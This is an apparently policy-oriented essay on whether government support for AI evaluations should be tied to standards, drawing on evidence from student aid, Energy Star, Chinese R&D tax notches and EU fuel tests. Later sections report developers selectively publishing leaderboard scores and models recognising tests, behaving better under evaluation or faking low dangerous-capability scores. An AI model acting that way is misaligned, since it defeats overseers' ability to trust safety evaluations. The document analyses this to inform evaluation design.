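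| White House accord | None | Not specified; presumably developer | Not specified; presumably developer | None yet; companies to develop standards together |

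## What counts as a distortion, and what counts as a correction

Governments offer tied support to change how firms behave, so a change in behaviour does not by itself count against a scheme. A distortion is a change that the terms of the support cause but that does not serve the support's purpose. A voucher that leads a developer to test a model it would otherwise have released untested has served its purpose, whereas one that leads a developer to postpone a planned test until vouchers are available has only caused a delay. Telling a correction from a distortion therefore requires knowing what was wrong with the market before the government intervened.

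### Why a market might buy too little evaluation

Much of the benefit of a good evaluation goes to people who did not pay for it. A new test for deceptive behaviour is useful to rival developers, regulators and the public, but the organisation that built it can charge only some of them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a simple model of this problem, in which the builder of a benchmark decides how much to spend on keeping it valid, meaning good at telling strong models from weak ones. The best outcome for society is for the builder to keep spending until the last £1 adds £1 of value for everyone. The builder receives only a fraction of that value, so it stops earlier. If the fraction is a quarter, it stops when the last £1 still adds £4 of value, and a subsidy covering three-quarters of the cost would give it reason to continue to the best level. Because the fraction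 is hard to measure, the model is better for showing that builders spend too little than for working out how much a government should pay.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. In the same model, a question is most informative when it is about as hard as the best AI systems can manage, and it loses its value once every system can answer it or it leaks into training data. AI systems passed human scores on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its release. Harder questions need more expert authors, so the cost of keeping a benchmark valid rises as AI improves, and a one-off grant would not solve this.

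Faulty AI can also harm people who had no part in the sale, such as someone who is wrongly profiled by a company's model and never finds out why. A developer that does not pay for such harm has too little reason to look for the fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats liability rules as the remedy where the harm to outsiders is large and quality is hard to see. Having to pay for the damage would give developers a reason to buy evaluations with their own money. Liability works less well for catastrophes, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

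Buyers also have trouble telling good evaluators from bad ones. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers of used cars cannot see quality, they won't pay extra for it, and the market for good cars suffers. Evaluation has the same weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often leave out the methods that outside evaluators used, and that some developers do not name the evaluators at all. The UK government acknowledges in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that the quality of what British firms sell as "AI assurance" (testing, auditing and related advice) is unclear. Buyers may not know what to ask for either. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by DSIT, the British technology department, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red-teaming.

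Small evaluators also struggle with fixed costs. Most of the 84 specialised AI assurance companies that DSIT counted in Britain are small or very small. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecoms and information policy, reported shortages of skilled staff, data, computing power and money. It favoured federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming, and wanted the government to build its own testing capacity as a backstop. Adan and colleagues cite surveys that found that auditors lacked shared standards and tools, and that most of the activity was in well-resourced places.

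Fixed costs are the weakest of these reasons for public money, because most industries have them and cover them with investment or loans. The case is stronger for something like shared testing software, which costs a lot to write and almost nothing to give to another user. Forecasts of unmet demand are also weak evidence. DSIT estimated that the British market earns between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion less than it might, but a firm that skips an evaluation because its chatbot is low-risk has not necessarily made a mistake.

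### The Oxford Martin memo

Thurnherr and colleagues, whose co-lead Robert Trager co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wrote a memo on how a government might fill these gaps. They first consider who is able to develop a given evaluation, which depends on factors such as expertise, money, model access and security clearance. Among those who are able, they favour whoever can work quickly and has no conflict of interest. A conflict matters less if a public body could tell that the finished evaluation doesn't work.

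For instance, the memo proposes that governments build their own tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, since these tests may need classified information. It also proposes funding several outside groups to build tests of whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon by giving them unclassified information, and perhaps requiring developers to build some too.

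The memo also lists ways to create a market for outside evaluators. Governments could publish free testing tools, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with its Inspect software, and give academics money and computing power. They could also accredit evaluators, take on some of their legal liability, and negotiate access to models on their behalf. Negotiated access could make evaluators less dependent on contracts from AI companies. Thurnherr and colleagues think direct help with costs and liability is useful for two to four years, after which governments should mostly oversee the market.

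Few of these measures need a required standard, since free software, computing power and help with access can go to evaluators whichever criteria they test against. So the spillover and fixed-cost arguments support public money in general, but not a condition attached to it. The best argument for the condition is that buyers, including governments, can't judge evaluators and need some minimum they can check. The memo suggests that governments publish guidelines on which evaluations they expect, but warns that overconfident guidelines could discourage evaluators from experimenting.

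### Windfalls, crowding out, price capture and barriers

Money that fills a real gap can still do harm or go to waste. In an invented example, an evaluation costs £50,000 and the government offers a £40,000 voucher towards it. Out of 100 developers, 60 would have bought an evaluation anyway, and the voucher persuades another 25. The government spends £3.4 million on 85 vouchers and gets only 25 extra evaluations, at a public cost of £136,000 each.

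Additionality is the part of the supported activity that would not have happened without the support, here 25 evaluations out of 85, or 29%. The £2.4 million that went to the other 60 developers is a windfall, not a distortion, because those developers did what they would have done anyway. A government that divided £3.4 million by 85 would think it was paying £40,000 per evaluation, but each additional evaluation cost £136,000. The scheme might still be worthwhile, since an evaluation that catches a dangerous fault could be worth far more than that.

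Crowding out means that public money replaces private money. In the example, developers would have spent £3 million on evaluations without the voucher but spend only £850,000 with it. Total spending on evaluation therefore rises by £1.25 million, although the government has put in £3.4 million. The same can happen with an evaluator's donors. If an evaluator wins a £1 million government grant and a foundation responds by cutting its own grant by £600,000, the evaluator gains only £400,000 and depends more on the government.

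Price capture happens when sellers raise their prices because buyers have a subsidy to spend. Suppose good evaluators are scarce, fees rise by £10,000, and the same 85 developers still buy. The evaluators collect an extra £850,000, a quarter of the subsidy, for the same work. A hospital without a voucher also pays £10,000 more for an evaluation. Over time, higher fees might attract more people into evaluation, which would be part of the correction. That is less likely if the rules limit entry, as in Connecticut's pilot, which approves no more than five evaluators.

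A condition can become a barrier for small firms because meeting it costs money, and the cost does not shrink with the size of the firm. Suppose it costs an evaluator £60,000 a year to qualify for the voucher scheme. That adds £2,000 to each evaluation for a firm that does 30 a year, and £20,000 for a firm that does three. The UK government cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, which found that certification took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost. Such a barrier is a distortion if the small evaluators it keeps out are as good as the large ones, because the scheme has then shrunk the field for no benefit. It is not a distortion if they are careless, since the condition is meant to keep careless evaluators out.

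### Student aid and college tuition

The best-known evidence on price capture comes from American colleges. In 1987 William Bennett, then the US education secretary, argued that federal student aid allowed colleges to raise tuition. Students can use this aid only at colleges that have existed for at least two years, are authorized by their state to operate, and are accredited by an agency the federal government approves. This is similar to a voucher that developers can spend only with approved evaluators.

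Cellini and Goldin (2014), in *Does Federal Student Aid Raise Tuition?*, compared tuition at for-profit colleges whose students can get federal aid with tuition at those whose students can't. Official statistics mostly omit the unaided colleges, so the researchers collected records from state regulators in Florida, Michigan and Wisconsin. They looked at similar courses, mostly short vocational certificates, and adjusted for factors such as course length and enrolment. In their preferred estimate, aided colleges charged about 78% more.

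Cellini and Goldin checked in two ways whether aided colleges charge more because they are better. First, they looked at courses shorter than 300 hours, which do not qualify for aid even at an aided college. Aided and unaided colleges in Florida charged about the same for these courses. Second, they looked at Florida's cosmetology schools, whose students take a state licensing exam. Pass rates were similar, at 67% for aided schools and 63% for unaided ones, and adjusting for them made little difference to the tuition gap. The gap averaged $3,903 per course at these schools, close to the $3,690 that they estimated the aid was worth to a typical student.

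The result for short courses also helps to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the standard. Accreditation applies to the whole college, so if its cost or prestige raised prices, an accredited college's short courses should have been more expensive too. They were not, which suggests that the money mattered more.

Among the cosmetology schools, tuition was much more closely related to quality, as measured by exam results, at unaided schools than at aided ones. The estimated tuition gap between aided and unaided schools almost disappears for a school where every student passes. That estimate extrapolates from a small sample, but it is what one would expect if a subsidy makes buyers less careful about what they pay for.

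The colleges may have spent the aid on recruiting students rather than keeping it as profit. Large national chains spent about 24% of their revenue on sales and marketing in 2009, and about $4,000 to recruit each new student, roughly the same as the tuition gap. Aided colleges also pay for accreditation, with an initial fee of around $5,000 to $10,000, and for administering the aid. Cellini and Goldin say they cannot measure who ends up with the subsidy, because they do not know what either kind of college would charge without the aid. They point out that many unaided colleges have survived for years at lower prices, which suggests that the teaching itself costs less than aided colleges charge.

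Results for other kinds of college are mixed. Cellini has since told Congress that she sees no compelling evidence that federal aid raises tuition at public and non-profit colleges, which have different incentives. *New Evidence on the Bennett Hypothesis and Federal Student Aid* (Kelchen, 2015) reports Christopher Lau's estimate that for-profit colleges captured about 57 cents of each extra dollar of grants, and community colleges 37 cents. AACRAO's *Will the new student loan limits actually drive down tuition?* mentions one study in which Texas graduate programmes raised prices by 64 cents for every extra dollar of loans, and others that found no clear link.

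Colleges can also capture aid without raising their advertised prices. Lesley Turner, whose work Cellini and Goldin review, found that for-profit colleges and less selective private non-profits captured about 22% of students' federal grants by cutting their own discounts. An evaluator could likewise cut its discounts for subsidized clients, and a government that checked only published fees would miss it.

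Open Campus' *Many Black graduates of for-profit colleges wouldn't choose them again* describes a programme, due to start in July 2026, that lets students use federal grants for short-term job training. The programme may provide a new test of whether aid caused the higher tuition. If it did, prices for some of these short courses should rise at colleges that can take the grants.

### Rebates for efficient appliances

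The best evidence on windfalls comes from an American rebate scheme. The 2009 economic stimulus gave states $300 million for rebates on household appliances that carried Energy Star, the federal label for efficient products. *Consumers' Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs* (Houde and Aldy, 2017) studied sales of refrigerators, clothes washers and dishwashers at a large national retailer. Because states started their rebates at different times, Houde and Aldy could compare weeks with and without a rebate while allowing for national trends.

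About 70% of the people who claimed a rebate would have bought an Energy Star appliance during the scheme anyway. Another 15% to 20% only changed the timing of their purchase by a few weeks. A $100 rebate raised refrigerator sales by 10% while the scheme ran, so an official who looked only at those weeks would have thought it had worked. When Houde and Aldy included the two months before the scheme and the two weeks after, the increase was about 1%. When they included three months on either side, they found no clear effect.

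One likely reason for the windfalls is that the label was already common. Before the rebates, Energy Star models made up 46% of refrigerator sales, 53% of washer sales and 75% of dishwasher sales. The standard was also an imperfect guide to energy savings. Many models only just met it, and it allowed large appliances to use more electricity than small ones, so some buyers used the rebate to get a bigger machine. Houde and Aldy estimate that saving one kilowatt-hour cost the public $1.10 for refrigerators, $0.46 for dishwashers and $0.21 for washers, compared with an average of about $0.06 for utilities' energy-saving programmes.

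D&R International, a consultancy that the Department of Energy hired to evaluate the scheme, was much more favourable, estimating that each refrigerator rebate saved 116 kilowatt-hours a year. Houde and Aldy could not get a figure that high even by assuming that there were no windfalls and every buyer had replaced an old refrigerator five years early. D&R's published report does not detail its methods. The department's own data covered only people who had claimed rebates, so they can't show what those people would have done without one.

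The scheme was also meant to get money into the economy during a recession. A windfall is less of a failure if the aim is partly to give households money, although only one state paid out any rebates in 2009. Houde and Aldy's cost estimates also leave out any response by manufacturers, so they would not include the benefit if the rebates encouraged firms to design more efficient appliances. This omission would matter more for AI, where one purpose of the support is to increase the number of capable evaluators.

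### What an AI scheme would have to measure

To measure the additionality of an AI voucher, a government would need to record who was buying evaluations before it announced the scheme. In some places almost everyone may already be buying them. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, so a voucher for that audit would be nearly all windfall. A voucher for smaller developers, whom the law does not cover, could fund far more evaluations that would not otherwise happen.

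The government would also need a comparison group. It could start the scheme at different times in different regions, as the American states did by accident, or hold a lottery if too many developers applied. Suppose 100 developers applied and 50 won vouchers. If the voucher worked as well as in the invented example, about 85% of the winners and 60% of the losers would buy an evaluation, a difference large enough to detect. A difference of ten percentage points would probably be indistinguishable from chance. The losers might hold off buying, hoping to win next time, which would make the voucher look more effective than it was. The count should therefore continue for some months after the scheme closes.

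Measuring price capture requires data on the fees developers pay after discounts, with and without vouchers. It also requires a measure of the work done, such as staff days, because a higher fee for a more thorough evaluation is not capture. Staufer and colleagues found that published evaluation reports contain almost no information about how the evaluator was paid, but a government could make disclosing it a condition of claiming the voucher. To measure crowding out, the government would need each evaluator's income by source for a few years before and after the scheme began.

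Barriers are harder to assess. The government could record which evaluators applied, which gave up, and how much they spent to qualify. It would still not know whether the ones that gave up were competent, unless it gave every applicant the same model with known faults and counted how many faults each one found.

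## How vendors behave when a standard decides who is paid

The critics' first premise is that vendors try to meet the condition for payment rather than serve its purpose. This premise is better supported than the other three, because tax returns, product registers and fuel receipts record what firms did when governments introduced or moved a threshold. Firms clearly respond to thresholds, but often in several ways at once, some of which serve the government's purpose.

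### The jump at the pass mark

Suppose a government pays £100,000 to every developer that scores at least 80 out of 100 in a safety audit, and each extra point costs £4,000 of genuine safety work. A developer at 76 can spend £16,000 and collect £100,000. A developer at 60 would still profit by spending £80,000, but one at 50 would have to spend £120,000 and is better off staying at 50. The grant gives no developer a reason to score above 80. Economists call such a jump in payoff a notch. It usually leads to "bunching", with many firms at the threshold and few just below it.

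Bunching shows that firms care about the mark, but it doesn't show how they reached it. The developer at 76 could make a real improvement by doing the £16,000 of safety work. A developer that had planned to reach 90 might stop just above the mark and spend the rest of its budget elsewhere. Relabelling means presenting old activity as what the standard requires, for example by filing ordinary software testing under "AI risk assessment". Engineering for the test means finding out what the auditor measures and improving only that.

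Relabelling and engineering for the test are often cheap, and they give the public little or nothing for its money. If a consultant charged £1,000 for each point added by rewriting documents, the developer scoring 76 would reach the mark for £4,000 instead of £16,000. Stopping at the mark is harder to judge, because it does harm only if the developer would have gone further without the grant.

### China's tax cut for research spending

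Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a large notch created by China's InnoCom programme. The programme cut the corporate income tax rate for qualifying high-tech firms to 15%, from 33% before a 2008 reform and from 25% after it. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development (R&D). Before 2008, the minimum was 5% for all firms. The reform changed it to 6% for firms with sales under 50 million yuan, 4% for those with sales between 50 and 200 million, and 3% for larger firms. Firms also had to meet rules about their staff and products, and pass a special audit.

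In tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011, small firms crowded at a research share of 6%, medium firms at 4% and large firms at 3%. No group crowded at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned firms provide a further check because they already paid low tax rates before 2008. They did not crowd then, but they began to crowd at 3% once the reform took those rates away.

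To measure how much research the notch added, Chen and colleagues estimated what the distribution would have looked like without it. They assumed that only firms in a band around the threshold had reacted, fitted a smooth curve to the number of firms outside the band, and used the curve to fill in the band. In 2011, large firms in the band reported 25% more research than the curve implied, medium firms 17% more and small firms 10% more. About 80% of the small firms that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it, as did half of the large ones, probably because the programme's other requirements were too hard for them to meet.

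Some of the increase was relabelled spending. Chinese accounts list R&D as a type of administrative expense, alongside items like office equipment and business travel, so a firm can move a bill from one line to another fairly easily. Administrative spending other than R&D fell abruptly at each threshold, and for large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The researchers found no similar break in sales or in other costs. Part of the drop could reflect more careful accounting, since a firm with a tax cut at stake might take more care in recording its research spending. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop was a real change, their other estimates barely moved.

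Chen and colleagues use a model of how firms choose between real and relabelled research to estimate that, on average, 24.2% of the R&D that participating firms reported was relabelled, with 4% for a firm near the bottom of the range and 42% for one near the top. An earlier working paper version, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), put relabelling at 30% of the reported increase in R&D. The two averages are not directly comparable, because much of what a firm reports is research it would have done anyway, so the same relabelling is a larger share of the increase than of the total.

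Real research also rose, by about 16% for the median participant. In the model, firms relabel more when they have few good research projects to spend on. Overstating research slightly costs a firm little, but the cost rises steeply as the overstatement grows, so firms far from the threshold can't reach it by relabelling alone. The programme might have been worth its cost. Chen and colleagues calculate that it breaks even if doubling research across all firms would raise each firm's productivity by 6.9% through shared knowledge, and they cite other studies that estimate this effect at around 20%.

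The Chinese evidence supports a weaker version of the first premise. A large reward for reaching a threshold led to a lot of false reporting, but also to a fair amount of what the government wanted, often in the same firm.

### Refrigerators at the Energy Star mark

The Energy Star label is a better place to look for firms that only just meet a standard. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, examined the refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003. To earn the label, a refrigerator had to use at least 10% less electricity than the federal legal maximum until 2004, 15% less until April 2008 and 20% less after that.

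Most models just met either the legal minimum for efficiency or the Energy Star requirement. Few exceeded the Energy Star requirement unless the government had announced a tougher one. This is consistent with Houde's earlier finding that some buyers look only for the label and ignore the more detailed energy figures, so they pay nothing extra for efficiency beyond the requirement. The label itself earns a price premium of 1% to 6%.

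Manufacturers usually had a year's notice before the requirement rose. Within that year they brought out models that met the new requirement, then dropped those that had lost the label. Bunching therefore keeps products from exceeding the requirement, but products still improve whenever it rises. A government that keeps raising the requirement can get steady improvement this way, though Houde mentions that manufacturers might hold back better technology so that the next requirement will be easier to meet.

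Houde's efficiency figures are those the manufacturers reported. For most of the programme's history, a firm got the label by submitting a list of products it said qualified. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) shows how little anyone checked. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, invented four companies, gave them websites and rented mailboxes, and applied for the label for 20 nonexistent products. By then a good deal of public money depended on the label. Federal agencies generally had to buy products that carried it or a similar energy department designation, some labelled products earned tax credits, and the stimulus rebates were on their way.

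Energy Star certified 15 of the 20 products, rejected two and did not respond about the other three. It approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and officials conceded that probably nobody had read its description. An "air cleaner" passed although its photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it.

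Only four of the 20 products were in categories that required independent verification. Energy Star rejected two of them, a light bulb and a ventilating fan, because officials checked with the outside body. These were its only rejections. For the third, an air cleaner, officials asked whether it met the outside laboratory's safety standard, received an email saying it did, and checked no further. The fourth never got an answer. Independent verification worked when officials confirmed that it had taken place, although two rejections are not much evidence.

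GAO's test shows that a dishonest firm could easily have got the Energy Star label, but not how many did. GAO also did not examine the checks that Energy Star made after products went on sale. Real manufacturers might have been mostly honest, or afraid of rivals testing their products. Still, in 2010 the government moved towards third-party certification with independent testing. Manufacturers complained about the cost, and Houde describes the result as a hybrid in which some firms go through an outside certifier and others still submit a list.

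### Cars that save fuel in the laboratory

Outside testing did not prevent gaming in the European car industry. Carmakers paid third-party facilities to run the official fuel test, in which a professional driver takes a car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. The rules allowed firms to remove optional equipment to save weight, tape over the seams in the bodywork, take off the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. Firms could also tune an engine to do well at the exact speeds in the test.

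For about a decade, the test result mostly served as information for buyers. In 2007, the EU announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each carmaker's new cars, calculated from the same test. If carmakers had left their ranges unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Around then, several countries also tied their car taxes to the test result.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' official ratings with their fuel use on the road, using a Dutch fuel-card company's data on about 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers. Cars released in 1998, the start of the sample, used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. For cars released in 2014, the gap was almost 55%. A typical 2014 car had an official rating of just under 4 litres per 100 kilometres but used about 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee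 conclude that about 65% of the improvement since the policy began was false.

Most of the drivers had company cars, and they may drive differently from other people. That would distort the size of the gap in any one year, but not its growth, unless their driving also changed. The growth remained after controlling for the car model, fuel type, distance driven and date of the fill-up. It also appeared at all ten of the largest brands in the data, so no single firm accounts for it. The main weakness is that the rules reached every carmaker at about the same time, leaving no unregulated firms for comparison. The timing is strong evidence, though not quite proof, that the policy caused the gap.

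Gaming emissions tests may have helped car buyers. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, carmakers that game the test avoid the cost of real compliance and pass some of the saving on in lower prices. Buyers gain more from the lower prices than they lose by choosing cars on false information, and the losses fall on those harmed by the extra emissions. An AI developer's customers could likewise be content with a weak safety certificate that made the product cheaper, particularly if the risk fell on other people. Their satisfaction would then be poor evidence of whether the certificate worked.

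### What AI developers already do

No AI scheme has tied payment to a pass mark for long enough to produce data like China's. The closest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. No public money depends on it, but a high ranking brings press coverage and customers.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests among 243 models. They found that an undisclosed policy let a few large developers test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. The site also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

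Picking the best of 27 scores helps a developer even if all 27 versions are equally good, because some will be lucky with their voters. The best of 27 random draws is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates that this luck is worth about 45 points on the Arena's rating scale when each model has had around 160 contests. That would make a model look as if it should beat an equal rival 56% of the time. With about 3,500 votes per model, the median at launch on the live site, the advantage from luck shrinks to about 10 points, or a 51% win rate. More testing can remove most of the luck, but it doesn't stop a developer from submitting a version that pleases voters and selling a different one.

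Singh and colleagues also tested how much a model gains from training on the leaderboard's own data. They trained one model with no Arena data and another with 70% Arena data, then compared them on questions from the same source. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows how much a developer could gain, not that any developer did this. Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of all the site's data, so they could have done so. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller developer with models on the same leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that their own model appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and the counts of private versions don't depend on their opinion of the site.

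There is direct evidence that developers choose which version to show, and experimental evidence that training towards a known test works. It is a fairly safe inference that they would do the same for a government certificate, since a subsidy would further reward something that already benefits them. Vendors would probably choose the scope of an audit in the same way. If the rules let a firm decide which product or department the auditor examines, it has an incentive to put forward the one most likely to pass and advertise the certificate as if it covered the whole company.

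### Models that recognise a test

Tuning an engine for the speeds in a fuel test takes an engineer who wants to cheat, but an AI model may behave differently under test without anyone intending it, because the model can often detect that it is being tested.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models hundreds of transcripts, some from safety and capability tests and others from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real-use transcript, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest.

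This measures only whether a model can spot a test when asked. During a task, the model might never consider whether it is being tested, or might notice and behave the same anyway. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any developer's ordinary traffic. But there is some evidence that recognition affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed.

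*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model's outputs referred to being under test so often that the results would have been unreliable. Without public money tied to the assessment, the developer loses only a page in its system card. If a certificate had been worth £5 million, both the developer and the evaluator would have had more reason to judge the results reliable enough.

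Nothing in this research shows that developers train models to recognise tests. Li and colleagues refer to work in which a model began to reason about whether it was being tested purely from training for general ability. A pass mark could still make the problem worse, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test is more likely to pass, and a developer that profits from this behaviour has less reason to remove it.

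### When aiming at the standard is the point

A defender of tied support can reply that vendors are supposed to aim to meet the standard. If the standard requires developers to check whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a developer that checks only because it is paid to has still checked. Similarly, people generally don't object when a builder follows the fire code to get a permit.

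Tying payment to a standard works when the measure stays close to the goal and is hard to fake. Refrigerator standards nearly meet both conditions if someone verifies the figures, because the government wanted appliances that use less electricity and the standard measured their electricity use. R&D spending does worse on both, because it is only a means to better technology and companies can inflate it through their bookkeeping.

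The fuel test is the most worrying case for a standard-setter because it once looked like a good measure. The gap between laboratory and road results was fairly small and stable while little depended on the test, but it widened after the result began to decide fines and taxes. A test's accuracy before money depends on it is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards, including for AI benchmarks that evaluators have used only for research.

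AI safety tests also tend to be easier to fake than ability tests. A model that can't solve a hard mathematics problem can't fake a correct solution unless the answers have leaked into its training data. But a model that sometimes deceives its users can behave honestly during a test, and one that could give correct instructions for making a weapon can give wrong ones. Developers want low scores on dangerous abilities and high scores on good behaviour, and a capable model could fake both.

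The criteria for an AI management system have a different weakness. They require things like policies, risk assessments and reviews, which a firm can partly assemble from documents it already has, so relabelling is the natural shortcut. An auditor who reads only the documents will have trouble telling a new risk process from an old one with a new title, so the defender's reply works best where auditors also look at what staff do.

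### Hidden tests, graded payments and later checks

One response is to keep the test secret. Kaggle, which runs data science competitions, shows entrants their scores on a public leaderboard but ranks them on separate data, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes. A model tuned to the public data may do badly on the rest. Secrecy is a good defence against training on known questions, but a model could still detect that it is being tested, because unfamiliar questions can look like test questions. Secrecy also makes it harder for a failing vendor to show that the test was wrong.

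Changing a test's questions does not always stop vendors from gaming it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write new questions every day, yet training on old ones still doubled a model's win rate in Singh and colleagues' experiment, because new questions resemble old ones. Preventing this takes new kinds of tests, which cost more. Raising the required level of performance, as Energy Star did, is cheaper and gets vendors to improve, but it does not help when they can fake the measure.

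Another response is to pay for each point instead of paying £100,000 at 80, which would remove the jump and give a developer at 81 a reason to reach 82. Chen and colleagues used their model to compare the Chinese notch with an American-style graded tax credit. If firms did not relabel, the credit lost far less tax revenue relative to the extra real research it produced, with a ratio of 0.15 against 2.5 for the notch. But every firm that does research can claim a credit, so tax officials have to spread their audits across more firms, and relabelling becomes easier. With relabelling under the credit set at 24%, the credit's ratio rose to 4.13 and the notch became the better choice. The two ratios were equal when firms relabelled about 14%.

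These simulations model one country's tax system, but the same reasoning applies here. A government could afford to examine a handful of frontier developers closely, and graded payment might well be better in that case. If thousands of small firms all want a voucher, it may be more sensible to set a pass mark and seriously audit the few that claim to have reached it. Graded payment would not discourage a developer from submitting the luckiest of 27 versions, since every extra point would be worth money.

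The remaining option is to check products after they are on sale. Fuel cards, rather than better laboratory tests, revealed the gap in the car ratings. The cards worked because nobody had collected the data for regulators, so carmakers had no reason to influence it. In the United States, rival manufacturers complained about LG's energy tests for its refrigerators, and the energy department later ordered LG to remove the Energy Star label from some of them by January 2010. GAO was less impressed by Energy Star's routine checks, which officials said covered only high-volume products because money was short.

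AI has no equivalent of the fuel card. Records of how models behave in real use belong mostly to developers and their customers. Li and colleagues describe a partial substitute, proposed by OpenAI researchers, in which the evaluator removes the model's last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. This makes the test look much more like ordinary use. But Li and colleagues found that such conversations still carry traces of the original model, even after several messages are replaced. The method also needs real conversations, which an outside evaluator would normally have to get from the developer.

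Later checks also need a penalty for failure. A vendor loses none of its £100,000 over a bad result a year later unless the government can take money back or has withheld part of it until then. The payment terms would have to allow this from the start. They would also have to cover updates, since the model on sale after a year may not be the one the evaluator tested.

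## Standards-led industrial policy: when the standard is meant to build an industry

Standards-led industrial policy means that a government chooses, funds or requires a standard at least partly to build up a domestic industry. On paper it can look just like safety regulation, because both reward firms for meeting written criteria. A single standard can also serve both aims.

Whether a standard is meant to improve safety or to build an industry matters when a foreign firm does well. If Britain required hospitals to have their AI systems tested against a standard, and a Danish firm ran the test better and more cheaply than any British one, a safety regulator would be pleased. A ministry that had introduced the requirement to create British testing companies would think it had partly failed.

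China has the most explicit version of this policy. In most countries, standards exist mainly so that products work together and buyers can compare them. Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) explain in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* that Chinese officials often also use standards to upgrade industry. They set the requirements high, so manufacturers have to improve. A standard can also help home firms by creating customers for them or by keeping foreign rivals out.

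When a standard is meant both to make AI safer and to build an auditing industry, it is harder to say what counts as a distortion. A superficial audit wastes money if the goal is safety, but it adds revenue and jobs, so it looks like a success if the goal is a larger industry.

### Britain's plan for an AI assurance industry

In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government says it wants both AI systems that people can trust and a British assurance industry that leads the world. It counted 524 companies in the British market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed around 12,500 people. It thinks the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

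That forecast is a poor measure of whether the policy works. It assumes that the country removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption, so it depends heavily on how many firms use AI. It also measures money rather than faults found. Third-party evaluators are only a small part of the market. The government put the number of UK-based assurance firms at 161, so some of the growth might go to foreign companies.

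The main funding on offer is the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, equal to about 1% of the market's 2024 value. It is meant to pay for new ways to find and deal with the risks of highly capable AI. As the government describes it, applicants would not have to test against a required standard, so the support would be untied. The fund could help with the problem that new tests benefit many people who never pay for them. In a smaller competition that ended in March 2025, four teams shared just over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI for bias, and their results are now public.

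The government said the fund would open for applications in spring 2026, but there appears to be no public record that it has opened or paid anyone. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, was updated on 28 July and still says the fund "will issue" the £11 million. It lists no call for applications and no awards. The entry could be out of date, but if the fund had opened in the spring, there would probably have been some public record of it by then.

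The other main promise has gone further. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to lay the groundwork for an AI assurance profession, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. BCS, Britain's professional body for IT, leads the consortium, and the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it. It is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills that assurance work requires, and map what information evaluators need from their clients. At about the same time, the government announced £200 million, 18 times the assurance fund, to help businesses adopt AI.

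### Why the government held back from certification

The government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance. It could certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes evaluators use (such as a bias audit), or have UKAS accredit whole firms. It chose to start with the professionals. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

Its main argument against certifying processes was that it might risk "inferring consensus where it does not exist". Suppose one evaluator checks a hiring tool for bias by comparing how often it recommends men and women, while another compares how often it wrongly rejects good candidates of each sex. A tool can pass one check and fail the other. If the government certified only the first method, buyers would reasonably assume that experts had agreed on that method, and the second evaluator would seem less competent.

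The government had other reasons too. Many of the technical standards are new and few firms use them. Evaluators often combine several methods for one client, so a certificate for one method would cover only part of the job. A certificate describes a method at one moment, which makes it harder for an evaluator to change the method as knowledge improves. Small firms might not be able to afford one. There were also too few standards to accredit firms against.

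These are good reasons to wait, particularly because bad methods are already on sale. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm, and an early quality mark might have gone to some of those tools.

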